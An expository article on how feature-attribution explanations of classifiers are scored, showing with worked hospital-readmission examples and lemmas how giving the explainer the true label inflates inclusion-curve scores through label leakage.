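# Retrospective and prospective evaluation of model explanations: what changes when the explainer knows the true label

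## What an explanation score measures and who knows the label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, usually by giving each label a probability. An explanation of a prediction points to the parts of the input that mattered. A common way to judge an explanation is to hide the rest of the input, have a model or person guess the label, and measure how good the guess was. The model or person guessing is the *scorer*, and the method, model or person that chooses what to show is the *explainer*.

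Prospective evaluation scores explanations produced using only the information available before the true label was known, while retrospective evaluation scores explanations produced with the true label as well. The score can be calculated the same way in both, but the results mean different things because an explainer that has the label can leave out the evidence against it.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The input is the discharge summary, and the features are its words. The *true label* is the outcome later recorded, readmitted or not. The *predicted label* is the outcome to which the classifier assigns the higher probability, and it may be wrong. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses this task among others, and gives the example of a summary containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain", where "pt"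 means "patient". The word "denies" is evidence against readmission, so it matters whether an explanation shows it.

Feature attribution is the usual first step towards an explanation. An attribution method gives every feature a number, and a higher number means a stronger relationship to the output. A passage of 128 words gets 128 numbers, more than a clinician would want to read. So one keeps only the words with the highest scores, say the top 10 percent (13 words, rounding up), and blanks out the rest. The remaining words are a *subset explanation*. A single list of scores yields many subset explanations, one for every cut-off.

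Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, represent a subset explanation as a mask of ones and zeros, which records the features the explainer selected, together with the values of those features. For an input $[a, b, c]$ and a mask $[0, 1, 1]$, the explanation is the mask together with $[b, c]$. The explanation has to include the positions because the same value can mean different things in different places. A heart rate above 110 occurs in healthy people, whereas a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. The drawback is that the choice of positions can itself carry information about the label (*encoding*).

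### Scoring by prediction

The scorer receives the subset explanation and assigns a probability to each label. The evaluator looks up the true label, takes the logarithm of the probability the scorer gave it, and averages over the patients in a test set. This average is the *log score*. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. If the patient was readmitted and the scorer had given readmission a probability of 0.8, that patient contributes −0.22 (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 would have contributed −0.69, and a probability of 0.1 would have contributed −2.30. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and a scorer does best on average by assigning the probabilities its evidence supports.

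Nobody knows in advance whether 5 percent of the words or 40 percent is the right amount to show. The evaluator therefore repeats the exercise for many values of $n$, keeping the top $n$ percent of features each time, and plots the log score against $n$. The result is an *inclusion curve*, and the area under it, the iAUC, condenses the curve into one number. As Jethani and colleagues define it,

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \text{Unif}(0,100)}\ \mathbb{E}_{F(x,y)}\Big[\log p_{\text{surr}}\big(y \mid m(x, \text{top}_n(e(x,y)))\big)\Big].$$

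Here $x$ is a patient's input and $y$ the true label, both drawn from the data distribution $F$. The attribution scores are $e(x,y)$, and $\text{top}_n$ turns them into a mask that keeps the highest $n$ percent. The function $m$ applies the mask, replacing each hidden feature with a placeholder. The scorer is $p_{\text{surr}}$, and the two expectations average over patients and over values of $n$ between 0 and 100. In practice, Jethani and colleagues computed the curve at thirteen values of $n$, concentrated near the two ends, and joined the points with straight lines to calculate the area under it.

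The curve starts and ends at the same values for every explainer. At $n = 0$ the scorer has only the frequency of each label, and at $n = 100$ it has the full input. The log score at $n = 100$ is the *full-input score*. Explainers can differ only between these two points, where a good one should raise the curve early.

An iAUC evaluates a ranking of features, and a single ranking can't always give the best subset of every size, whereas choosing each subset freely could. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features, where $x_3$ alone almost determines the label, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine it completely together but predict little separately. The best single feature is $x_3$ and the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, but no ranking can give both, since its top two features must include its top one. So the top 10 percent of features from a high-scoring method are not necessarily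 the most predictive 10 percent.

The scorer in this procedure is a *surrogate model*, a separate model that the evaluator trains for this purpose. The original classifier learned only from complete summaries, so if its predictions got worse on blanked-out ones, the cause could be either the loss of important words or the unfamiliar input. An earlier remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), masks the features that an explainer ranked highest and trains a new model on the masked inputs. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Evaluating XAI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, list several objections to ROAR. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it no longer tests the explanation against the original model. The masked regions are also not random, so their shape can reveal the class. In one slide's example, the picture's background and the shape and size of the masked region suggest an insect.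 Retrained models reached 63 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 90 percent of the features masked, which Covert and Lee find suspiciously high.

Training the surrogate on random masks removes the link between the label and which features are hidden, at least during training, so the model gains nothing by learning to predict the label from the mask. The evaluator takes a case, replaces a random set of features with a placeholder that never occurs in real data, and adjusts the model so that its probabilities come as close as possible to the distribution of the label given the full input. (Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.) With ideal training, the model's output for any set of visible features $S$ is $F(y \mid x_S)$, the actual frequency of each label among cases that share the visible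 values. The same surrogate can then score every explainer, which takes less computation than retraining for each and makes their scores comparable. Puli and colleagues discuss this kind of scoring, for a single subset per case, under the name EVAL-X.

Real surrogates fall short of the ideal. Jethani and colleagues compared theirs with the original classifiers on complete inputs, using the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Both scored 0.997 on electrocardiograms. On retinal photographs the surrogate scored 0.951 and the classifier 0.947, and on discharge summaries they scored 0.774 and 0.775. These results are good evidence for the surrogate's accuracy at the right-hand end of the inclusion curve, where the input is complete, but much weaker evidence for the middle, where only part of it is included. A passage of 128 words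 has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible subsets, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### Where the true label enters

The true label $y$ appears twice in the formula for the iAUC. In $\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid \dots)$, it is used to mark the scorer's answer, which requires some recorded answer. In $e(x,y)$, the explainer uses it to decide what to show, which scoring by prediction does not require. Using labels to mark answers therefore does not make a test retrospective. Hiding the label from the scorer does not make a test fair either, since the scorer never sees it in the retrospective or the prospective evaluation.

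Three explainers need separate names:

- $e(x)$ works from the input alone.
- $e(x, \hat{y})$ works from the input and the predicted label $\hat{y}$.
- $e(x, y)$ works from the input and the true label.

An explainer that uses the predicted label $\hat{y}$ is still a function of the input, since the classifier computes $\hat{y}$ from $x$. Scoring it is therefore a prospective evaluation, as is scoring $e(x)$. Only $e(x, y)$ uses something that does not come from the input. This makes *label leakage* possible, where information about the true label enters the explanation because the explainer was given $y$.

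Why would anyone tell it? Largely because the most widely used attribution methods cannot run until somebody names a class. SHAP, for instance, hides random sets of features and notes the model's probability for a class $c$ each time. It then fits one weight per feature, so that the weights of the visible features add up as nearly as possible to that probability minus a baseline. In symbols, it chooses the vector of weights $\phi$ that minimises

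$$\mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\Big[\big(p_{\text{model}}(c \mid m(x,s)) - s^{\top}\phi - F(c)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s$ is a random mask and $F(c)$ is the baseline for class $c$. LIME fits weights in much the same way, but it gives masked copies more influence the closer they are to the original input, and it adds a penalty for complicated explanations. Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, takes a different route. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the procedure, it computes the gradient of the score for a target class $c$ with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, the grids of numbers in which the network registers visual patterns. From the gradients it derives a weight for each map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative value to zero. That last step wipes out any region that counts, on balance, against the named class.

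In the hospital case, which has only two labels, switching $c$ from one label to the other reverses SHAP's ranking of the words. The two probabilities add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the weights for "not readmitted" are the weights for "readmitted" with their signs reversed. If "denies" is near the bottom of one list, it is near the top of the other. Ties aside, the two top-10-percent extracts have no words in common, so whoever chooses $c$ determines which extract the scorer reads.

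A test set includes the true labels, so it is easy to use them as $c$. Some methods do this on purpose. *IMPACTX* (2025), which trains image classifiers with the help of explanations, uses an attribution map for the true class of every training image so that the classifier can learn from maps that fit the correct label. This is fine for training, but it becomes a problem when someone reports how well maps made this way predict the label. If $c$ is instead the same class for all cases, as when a chemist asks which parts of each molecule favour blocking bacterial growth, the explanation depends only on $x$ and so belongs with $e(x)$. Other methods, such as REAL-X, do not take a class as input at all.

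Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that an accuracy test compares a model's answer with a true label that the model cannot access. The usual metrics for explanations contain no such withheld information, because they compare the model's output before and after someone removes or restores the important features. An explainer can therefore search directly for the explanation with the best value. Zhou and Shah did so on a classifier of film reviews, building up the ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On their combined metric the search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods they compared. The comparison was fair, since every explainer had access to the same model. With a log score against recorded outcomes, however, an explainer can search for the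 subset that maximises the probability of the true label only if it has that label, so a rule about who may see the label determines whether the explainer can run this search.

### Explaining the data or explaining the model

"Which words matter?" can mean which words predict what happens to patients, or which words drive the classifier's output, whether or not the classifier is accurate. Zhou and Shah mention a skin-cancer detector that may work by picking up surgery markers in the image. If it does, an explanation that highlights the markers is correct about the model but gives a doctor no information about the biology of the lesion.

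Covert and Lee point out that if we compare an explanation with what matters in the world, a poor result may come from the model, because a good result requires both a correct explanation and a model that relies on the right signals. Testing an explanation against the world is the same as testing it against the model only if the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, a goal that training seldom achieves.

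A related choice arises inside attribution methods, and the usual reference is *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Suppose two blood measurements rise and fall together, but the classifier uses only one of them. When a method hides a measurement, it has to assume something about the missing value. If it ignores the other measurement when filling in that value, only the measurement the classifier uses gets credit. Filling in the value in line with the correlation also gives the unused measurement some credit, because it is informative. The 2020 paper argues that neither approach is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the matter as controversial.

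The iAUC, as defined above, scores an explanation as an explanation of the data. Its ideal surrogate reproduces the frequencies of real outcomes, and the surrogate's answers are scored against the true label. This holds even when the explainer is SHAP or Grad-CAM, which query the classifier, so a faithful explanation of a bad classifier can get a low iAUC. To score it as an explanation of the model instead, one would train the surrogate to imitate the classifier's output and score its answers against the predicted label. The explainer could then have that label as soon as the classifier has run, without waiting 30 days. The difference between retrospective and prospective evaluation matters for explanations of the data, where the input does not determine the outcome.

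### The words "retrospective" and "prospective"

The terms "retrospective" and "prospective" do not appear to be established vocabulary for this distinction, and they have no clear origin. Jethani and colleagues call a method "class-dependent" if its scores change with the class one names, and they then separate methods that use the true label from those that use the predicted one. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest term, "prospective explanation", in the context of forecasting experiments. An AI research agent explains why a planned change to a machine-learning set-up should work, the researchers freeze the explanation before opening the results, and a forecaster then predicts the outcome with and without it. The requirement is similar, in that the explanation must exist before the answer does, but the forecaster predicts a numerical effect rather than a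 classifier's label.

Other writers use these words, or similar ones, for different contrasts. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of explanation research, a retrospective explanation accounts for something that has already happened, and prospective reasoning projects what may happen next. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sorts explanations by whether they come before the event they explain (ante-hoc), during it, or after it (post-hoc). A post-hoc explanation can still be prospective in the sense used here. If the classifier flags a patient on Monday and SHAP explains the flag on Tuesday, the explanation comes after the prediction but weeks before anyone knows whether the patient will return.

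These terms are most likely to be confused with their use in clinical research, where a retrospective study uses existing records and a prospective one enrols patients and follows them up. A prospective evaluation of explanations can use existing records if the evaluator withholds the outcomes from the explainer and uses them only to grade the scorer. Jethani and colleagues used the same existing datasets for both kinds of evaluation, with the true label naming the class in one and the predicted label naming it in the other. A prospective clinical study can also include a retrospective evaluation, for example if a hospital follows new patients for a month and then gives their outcomes to the explainer before it writes anything.

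The restriction applies only to the label of the case being explained. Classifiers, surrogates and learned explainers such as REAL-X can all train on past cases with known outcomes, as long as those cases are not in the test set. Evaluators using old records should also check whether the input contains the outcome. A discharge summary amended after the patient came back would reveal it to the explainer, even if the evaluator had hidden the label column.

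## How knowing the true label raises the score

Suppose a patient was readmitted within 30 days, and the evaluator runs SHAP with the true label, "readmitted", as the class to explain. The word "denies" counts against readmission, so it ranks near the bottom and is left out of the top-10-percent extract, while "chest pain" may well remain. The scorer receives an extract that appears to describe a patient with chest pain and gives readmission a high probability. Because the patient was readmitted, the explanation scores well.

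Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical numbers. Given the whole summary, the patient's chance of readmission is 55 percent, and without the word "denies" it appears to be 80 percent. The patient's contribution to the log score rises from −0.60 to −0.22. The score improves even though the scorer has less evidence, because the missing word had lowered the predicted chance of readmission for a patient who was readmitted.

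Hiding a word like this pays only if the explainer knows which way is wrong. Imagine 100 patients whose summaries all justify the same 55 percent, of whom 55 come back. An explainer without the label can't tell them apart. If it hides "denies" in every summary, the scorer answers 80 percent for everyone. The 55 who return each gain 0.37, but for the other 45 the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.45 to 0.20, which costs 0.81 each. The average changes by −0.16, so the explainer would have done better to leave the word in. An explainer with the label can hide "denies" for the 55 and keep it for the 45, which gains 0.21 on average and costs nothing. (It could do better still by hiding "chest pain" for the 45.)

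This is label leakage. Two patients with identical summaries get different extracts because one returned and the other did not. Anyone who compared the extracts would learn something about the outcomes that is not in the summaries.

### A worked example with two features

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of the patients are readmitted, and each patient's record has two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A feature "matches" the label if it is "yes" for a patient who is readmitted or "no" for one who is not. $x_1$ matches in 80 percent of cases and $x_2$ in 70 percent. Given the label, the two features are independent, so both match in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of cases. The explanation is allowed to show only one of them.

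A scorer with the full input has to weigh both features. When both match, the same pair of values could have come from a patient with the other label and two misleading features, which happens in 6 percent of cases. The scorer gives the true label a probability of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.903. When only $x_1$ matches, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.632. The other two rows of the table are calculated the same way.

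| Features that match the true label | Share of cases | Probability of true label, full input | Probability, always showing $x_1$ | Label-aware explainer shows | Probability, label-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | 0.903 | 0.8 | $x_1$ | 0.8 |
| Only $x_1$ | 0.24 | 0.632 | 0.8 | $x_1$ | 0.8 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.14 | 0.368 | 0.2 | $x_2$ | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.097 | 0.2 | $x_2$ | 0.3 |
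| **Log score** | | −0.447 | −0.500 | | −0.301 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% | | 94% |

The label-aware explainer shows whichever feature gives the true label the higher probability. If $x_1$ matches, that is $x_1$. If only $x_2$ matches, it is $x_2$. If neither does, the explainer still has to show something and picks $x_2$, because a misleading $x_2$ leaves the true label with 0.3 and a misleading $x_1$ leaves it with 0.2. The log score is then

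$$0.80 \ln 0.8 + 0.14 \ln 0.7 + 0.06 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.301,$$

which is better than the −0.447 of a scorer that sees both features.

In the 56 percent of cases where both features match the true label, the label-aware explainer hides a piece of confirming evidence, and the scorer gives the true label a probability of 0.8 instead of the 0.903 that the full input would have justified. Gains in the remaining 44 percent, where at least one feature points the wrong way, more than offset this loss. Even when both features mislead, as in the last row, hiding the more misleading one raises the true label's probability from 0.097 to 0.3.

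The most accurate rule that uses only the two features always follows $x_1$, the more reliable one, and is right 80 percent of the time. The scorer that reads the label-aware explanations is right 94 percent of the time, and fails only when both features point to the wrong label.

The same numbers also give an inclusion curve. With no features, the scorer outputs 0.5, which gives a log score of −0.693. Showing $x_1$ raises the score to −0.500, and adding $x_2$ raises it to −0.447. With the label-aware ranking, the score rises from −0.693 to −0.301 and then falls to −0.447, because the second step adds the evidence that the explainer ranked last.

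### Taking selected evidence at face value

When the scorer in the example is given that $x_1$ is "yes", it outputs 0.8, which is correct if the explainer always shows $x_1$. But the label-aware explainer shows $x_1$ only when it matches the label, so a scorer that used this rule could predict the label with certainty. Its log score would be −0.122 instead of −0.301.

A surrogate trained on random masks cannot learn the rule, but this removes only part of the problem. One-sided evidence raises the score even when the scorer does not account for its being one-sided, and in this example that effect alone makes the evidence score higher than the full input.

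The Monty Hall puzzle is a well-known example of the general difficulty. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door and reveals a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, because the host's choice of door depended on where the car was. A contestant who considers only that the open door had a goat behind it will wrongly conclude that the car is equally likely to be behind either of the other two. Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that the contestant has to consider everything the host might have done in each situation, as well as what the host revealed.

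Grünwald and Halpern also examine when this extra reasoning is unnecessary. It can be skipped if a given piece of evidence is equally likely to be received in every situation in which it is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". An explainer that always shows $x_1$ meets this condition. The label-aware explainer doesn't, because when $x_1$ is "yes" it always shows $x_1$ for a patient who returns and never for one who doesn't. They find that the condition holds rather rarely, which is a reason to be cautious about taking selected evidence at face value in general.

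A condition of the same form appears in research on explanations. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection is free of leakage if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected features, and not on the label or any hidden value. An explainer that uses the true label to choose what to show breaks this condition directly. Their term "label leakage" is broader than the term as used here, because it covers any case where knowing which explainer made the selection changes the probability of a label. This can happen with an explainer that never had the label but reacted to a hidden feature.

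Telling the scorer how the explainer works does not repair a retrospective test. The scorer's probabilities would then be correct, as the informed contestant's are, but the explanation would still contain part of the answer, and the log score would rise further, from −0.301 to −0.122 in the example. To repair the test, the evaluator has to change what the explainer knows.

### A label-aware explanation can beat the full input

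Jethani and colleagues state the effect as a lemma. Write $x_{\text{top}_n(e)}$ for the features that remain after keeping the top $n$ percent.

**Lemma 1.** There are a data distribution $F$, a label-aware explainer $e(x,y)$ and a value of $n$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{F(x,y)}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}_{F(x,y)}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

The left side is the log score of an ideal scorer given only the explanation, and the right side is the full-input score. The lemma is only that such a case exists, so the two-feature example above is enough to prove it (−0.301 against −0.447, at $n = 50$).

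In their proof, Jethani and colleagues use a neater example, in which the explainer never loses. The feature $x_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is always ½. The label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which lies between ¼ and ¾. Because $x_2$ never varies, it carries no information, and a scorer that sees only $x_2$ outputs ½.

The explainer follows a simple rule. If $x_1$ favours the true label (it is above ½ and the label is 1, or below ½ and the label is 0), the explainer shows $x_1$. Otherwise it shows $x_2$. The proof then takes three steps:

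1. When the explainer shows $x_1$, the scorer has everything informative in the input and gives the true label the same probability as it would with the full input.
2. When the explainer shows $x_2$, the scorer gives the true label ½. The full input would have given it less than ½, because $x_1$ pointed the other way.
3. The scorer therefore never does worse than with the full input. It does strictly better in a share of cases that is greater than zero, so its average is higher.

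The average score is about −0.650 with the full input, −0.549 with the label-aware explanation, and −0.693 with no information. Always seeing $x_1$ therefore raises the score by 0.043, and withholding $x_1$ whenever it would lower the score adds another 0.101. In those cases the explainer shows $x_2$ instead, which is constant and so carries no information. A real discharge summary has plenty of uninformative words that an explainer could use in the same way.

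Both examples are artificial, but the effect requires few assumptions. Suppose a label-aware explainer can choose a subset of any size, and for each case it picks the one that gives the true label the highest probability. The full input is one of the options, so the explainer can never do worse than the full-input score. It does better if some cases contain removable evidence against the true label, as they do in most prediction problems with uncertain outcomes. The exception is when the input completely determines the label, because the full-input score is then zero and no explanation can improve on it.

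### An explanation made without the label cannot

The second result is what makes the first one useful.

**Lemma 2.** If an explainer $e(x)$ does not have the true label, the inequality in Lemma 1 fails for every data distribution and every $n$.

A short way to prove it starts with a single input $x$. Among all cases with exactly this input, a share $F(y \mid x)$ has label $y$. The explainer can't distinguish these cases, so it gives them all the same explanation, and the scorer gives them all the same probabilities. Call these $q(y)$. The scorer's average log score on these cases is $\sum_y F(y \mid x) \log q(y)$. With the full input, an ideal scorer would have used $F(y \mid x)$ itself, and the difference between the two averages is

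$$\sum_y F(y \mid x)\log F(y \mid x) - \sum_y F(y \mid x)\log q(y) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y)\big) \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So for every input, the explanation does at best as well as the full input, and the same holds on average over inputs.

The argument holds for any $q$, so it covers a scorer that takes the explanation at face value, one that knows the explainer's rule, and one that makes mistakes. It also covers explainers that choose features partly at random, as long as the randomness does not depend on the label.

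Jethani and colleagues reach the same result through information theory. They model this as a chain in which the label generates the input and the input generates the explanation. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Hiding features is a kind of processing, so the explanation can't carry more information about the label than the input did. The best attainable log score is the negative of the label's conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about the label, and hiding features cannot reduce that uncertainty. If the scorer's probabilities differ from the true conditional probabilities, the score drops further by a Kullback–Leibler term.

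The proof fails for a label-aware explainer because the explainer can choose what to show based on the outcome. Take a patient in the two-feature example for whom $x_1$ is "yes" and $x_2$ is "no". If the patient returns, the explainer shows $x_1$, and the scorer gives "readmitted" a probability of 0.8. If an identical patient does not return, the explainer shows $x_2$, and the scorer gives "not readmitted" 0.7. The two probabilities that count towards the score add up to 1.5. With the full input they are 0.632 and 0.368, which add up to 1, as they must in any single forecast. In effect, the explainer has the scorer make a different forecast for each outcome and submits the one that favours the true label. In the information-theoretic version, the chain has an extra arrow from the label directly to the explanation, so the data processing inequality no longer applies.

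Lemma 2 holds on average, but a label-free explanation can score higher than the full input on individual cases. If the explainer always shows $x_1$, the predicted probability of readmission for the patient just described is 0.8 instead of 0.632. The explanation scores higher than the full input if the patient is readmitted. If the patient is not readmitted, the correct outcome gets a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.368, and over many such patients the losses outweigh the gains.

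### The full-input score as a ceiling

Together, the two lemmas show that in prospective evaluation, where the explainer works from the input alone, its average score can't exceed the full-input score. An explainer that also has the true label can exceed it. So when a report shows 10 percent of the words predicting an outcome better than all of them, it is natural to suspect that the explainer had the true labels. The result isn't evidence that the method found the words that matter and removed the noise, because an ideal scorer would ignore the noise in the full text anyway.

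The ceiling is ideal because it uses $F(y \mid x)$, which nobody can compute for real discharge summaries. The evaluator instead measures the full-input score with a surrogate model, whose errors on complete inputs push the measured ceiling below the true one. Jethani and colleagues point out that the surrogate may learn more easily from a few features than from many, so an explanation that doesn't use the label can still score above the measured ceiling. With a small test set, chance can also move scores in either direction. A score above the measured ceiling could therefore come from the explainer's knowledge of the label, surrogate error or chance, and its size alone doesn't identify which.

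One way to separate them is to score a label-free explainer with the same surrogate on the same cases. By Lemma 2, its true score cannot exceed the ceiling, so any measured excess must come from estimation error or chance. Jethani and colleagues use this comparison when interpreting their measured inclusion curves. It gives only a rough idea of the error, because the surrogate may be more accurate on one explainer's subsets than on another's.

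A score below the ceiling is harder to interpret, because the explainer may still have used the label. In the two-feature example, suppose that one record in five accidentally includes the outcome. The explainer makes its label-aware choice for those records and shows $x_1$ for the rest. Its log score is 0.2 × (−0.301) + 0.8 × (−0.500) ≈ −0.460. This is below the ceiling, the full-input score of −0.447, even though a fifth of the explanations depend on the label. The score exceeds the ceiling only when the explainer has the label in more than about 27 percent of cases.

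Because hiding features removes information, even the best label-free explanation usually scores below the full input. A comparison with the full input therefore reveals leakage only after it has made up this difference. In the example, the best label-free score for a single feature is −0.500, so −0.460 looks suspicious. But for a 128-word passage, nobody knows the best score a label-free explanation could reach by showing 10 percent of the words. The fewer words an explanation shows, the more leakage can usually go unnoticed.

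Switching to another score doesn't solve this either. Puli and colleagues prove that three existing scores, including ROAR and EVAL-X, do not reliably rank explanations that encode extra information below those that don't. Their result concerns encoding in general, not only explainers that were given the label, but it also means that a good score doesn't rule out encoding. For label leakage specifically, the evaluator can check more directly by finding out whether the explainer had the true label when it chose what to show.

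### Adversarial selection without an adversary

Label leakage does not require a dishonest explainer, even though selecting evidence for one side and hiding the rest is what we would expect from someone trying to mislead the scorer.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) describe "adversarial contexts" in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. In their example, a bank turns down a loan and the customer wants to contest the decision as discriminatory. The bank expects this, so it has no incentive to reveal how its system works. In a cooperative context, both sides want the most suitable and insightful explanation possible.

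The hospital is a cooperative context by this definition, because the people who run SHAP and the people who read its output both want to know which words matter, and SHAP has no interests of its own. Everyone acts reasonably, but the extract still reads much like one written by a biased advocate for readmission. The selection is adversarial in its effect on the scorer because it leaves out evidence the scorer needs to reach the right probability.

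The same goes for people. A doctor who marks the warning signs in an old discharge summary, knowing that the patient came back, will naturally mark "chest pain" and pass over whatever sounded reassuring. The doctor may sincerely believe these were the important words, but might have marked different ones if the patient had stayed well.

A developer can honestly try to improve an explainer by tuning it to the log score, but if the explainer has access to the true label, better tuning makes the evidence more one-sided. This is because the subset with the highest log score is by definition the one that makes the true label look most probable. In the two-feature example, the rule that scores −0.301 is the best rule for someone who has the label and may show one feature.

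Training can favour leaking even in explainers that never receive the label. *Hide&Seek* (2026) analyses systems in which one network selects features and another predicts from them. It proves that, under certain conditions, there is a leaking pair of networks with a lower training loss than the intended pair, even though the leaking pair hides a feature that matters. The paper notes that training may never find such a pair, for instance because it settles in a local minimum. Still, a developer who picks the pair with the lowest loss could unintentionally choose a leaking one.

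## Explaining the predicted label instead

The usual fix is to run SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM on $\hat{y}$, the classifier's predicted label. The hospital has this label on the day of discharge. The classifier computes it from the input alone, so Lemma 2 applies, and with an ideal scorer the average log score cannot exceed the full-input score.

This holds however bad the classifier is. When the classifier predicts the wrong label, the explainer picks out evidence for that label, the scorer assigns that label more probability, and the log score falls. A label-aware explainer's score never falls for this reason.

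In the two-feature example, the most accurate classifier always follows $x_1$. An explainer that shows whichever feature makes the predicted label look more probable therefore always shows $x_1$. Its log score is −0.500, below the full-input score of −0.447.

### Right on average, wrong for the patient

The average does not show what happens to individual patients. The table compares the predicted label's probability given both features with its probability given only the feature shown.

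| | Share of cases | Full input | Shown feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 62% | 90% | 80% |
| Features conflict | 38% | 63% | 80% |
| **All cases** | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The predicted label is right 80 percent of the time, so a scorer that always gives it an 80 percent chance of being right is accurate on average. But when a patient's features conflict, the extract makes the predicted label seem 17 percentage points more likely to be right than it is. The reader can't tell, because the extract leaves out the conflicting feature.

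Jethani and colleagues state the general result as their third lemma.

**Lemma 3.** There is an explainer $e(x, \hat{y})$ for which, for some $n$ and some input $x$ that occurs with positive probability,

$$F(y = \hat{y} \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,\hat{y}))}) > F(y = \hat{y} \mid x).$$

The row for conflicting features is enough to prove it. The overstatements and understatements cancel in that example, but they don't in the three-label example that Jethani and colleagues use for their proof. There, $x_1$ is 1 in 80 percent of cases and, independently, $x_2$ is 1 in half of all cases. Label 1 is certain when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and has probability ½ otherwise, with the other two labels sharing the rest equally. The classifier therefore always predicts label 1. The explainer shows $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$, and $x_2$ otherwise.

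| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of cases | Probability of label 1, full input | Feature shown | Probability of label 1, shown feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 50% | $x_1$ | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 100% | $x_1$ | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% | $x_2$ | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | $x_2$ | 90% |

In the last row, the scorer is given $x_2 = 0$. This is normally strong evidence for label 1, because $x_1$ is usually 1 and label 1 is then certain. But this explainer shows $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is 0, and in those cases $x_2$ makes no difference to the label. The scorer therefore assigns label 1 a probability of 90 percent whenever it is given $x_2 = 0$, although the correct probability is 50 percent.

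Across all cases, the scorer gives the predicted label an average probability of 74 percent, but that label is right only 70 percent of the time. The explainer therefore still makes the classifier's predictions look more certain, on average, than they are. The log score is about −0.848, below the full-input score of −0.624, as Lemma 2 requires.

Jethani and colleagues describe how this could matter on a hospital ward. A model uses data that include the clinical notes to put a patient's risk of death at 52 percent. A clinician starting a shift has no time to read all the notes and reads only the passages that an explainer has highlighted for the predicted label, death. Because the highlights favour passages that point towards death, the clinician may miss passages that point towards survival, even if those would have helped in deciding how to care for the patient. Printing "52 percent" next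 to the highlights would give the clinician the model's estimate, but not the evidence for survival.

The extract also depends on which side of 50 percent the prediction falls. At 48 percent, the predicted label would be survival and SHAP's ranking would reverse, so two patients with almost the same risk could get completely different extracts.

One remedy is to read the explanation for every label. Jethani and colleagues recommend this to anyone who uses a method that explains one class at a time, but they doubt that people can do it in practice. Their retinal photographs have five possible grades of disease, so a doctor would have to combine five explanations for each photograph.

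### The best explanation without the true label

Jethani and colleagues derive which explanation an explainer should choose to maximise iAUC when it doesn't have the true label. This explanation does not favour any one label.

The derivation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. Written out for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the labels, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

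Here $P$ is the distribution given the full input and $Q$ is the distribution given the extract. The divergence becomes large when a label that is likely under $P$ has a very low probability under $Q$.

With an ideal surrogate and an explainer $e(x)$, the iAUC is

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{F(x)} \sum_y F(y \mid x) \log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))}).$$

The sum over $y$ appears because the explainer must choose before it has the outcome, so each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Subtracting the full-input score, which no choice of explainer changes, leaves the negative of an average divergence, as in the proof of Lemma 2. The best explainer is therefore

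$$e^* = \arg\min_e\ \mathbb{E}_{F(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))})\big)\Big].$$

The explainer ranks the features so that the label's distribution given the extracts is as close as possible to its distribution given the full input. For the patient with a 55 percent chance of readmission, an extract that suggests 80 percent has a divergence of 0.159. An extract that included "denies" and suggested 60 percent would have a divergence of 0.005, and the explainer would select it over the first whether or not the patient was later readmitted.

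Jethani and colleagues call a method *distribution-aware* if it works from the input alone, measures how much hiding or changing features shifts the label's distribution, and prefers explanations that shift it less. REAL-X, for example, trains a network to select small subsets of features with a low expected divergence. In practice, such methods use probabilities from a surrogate model.

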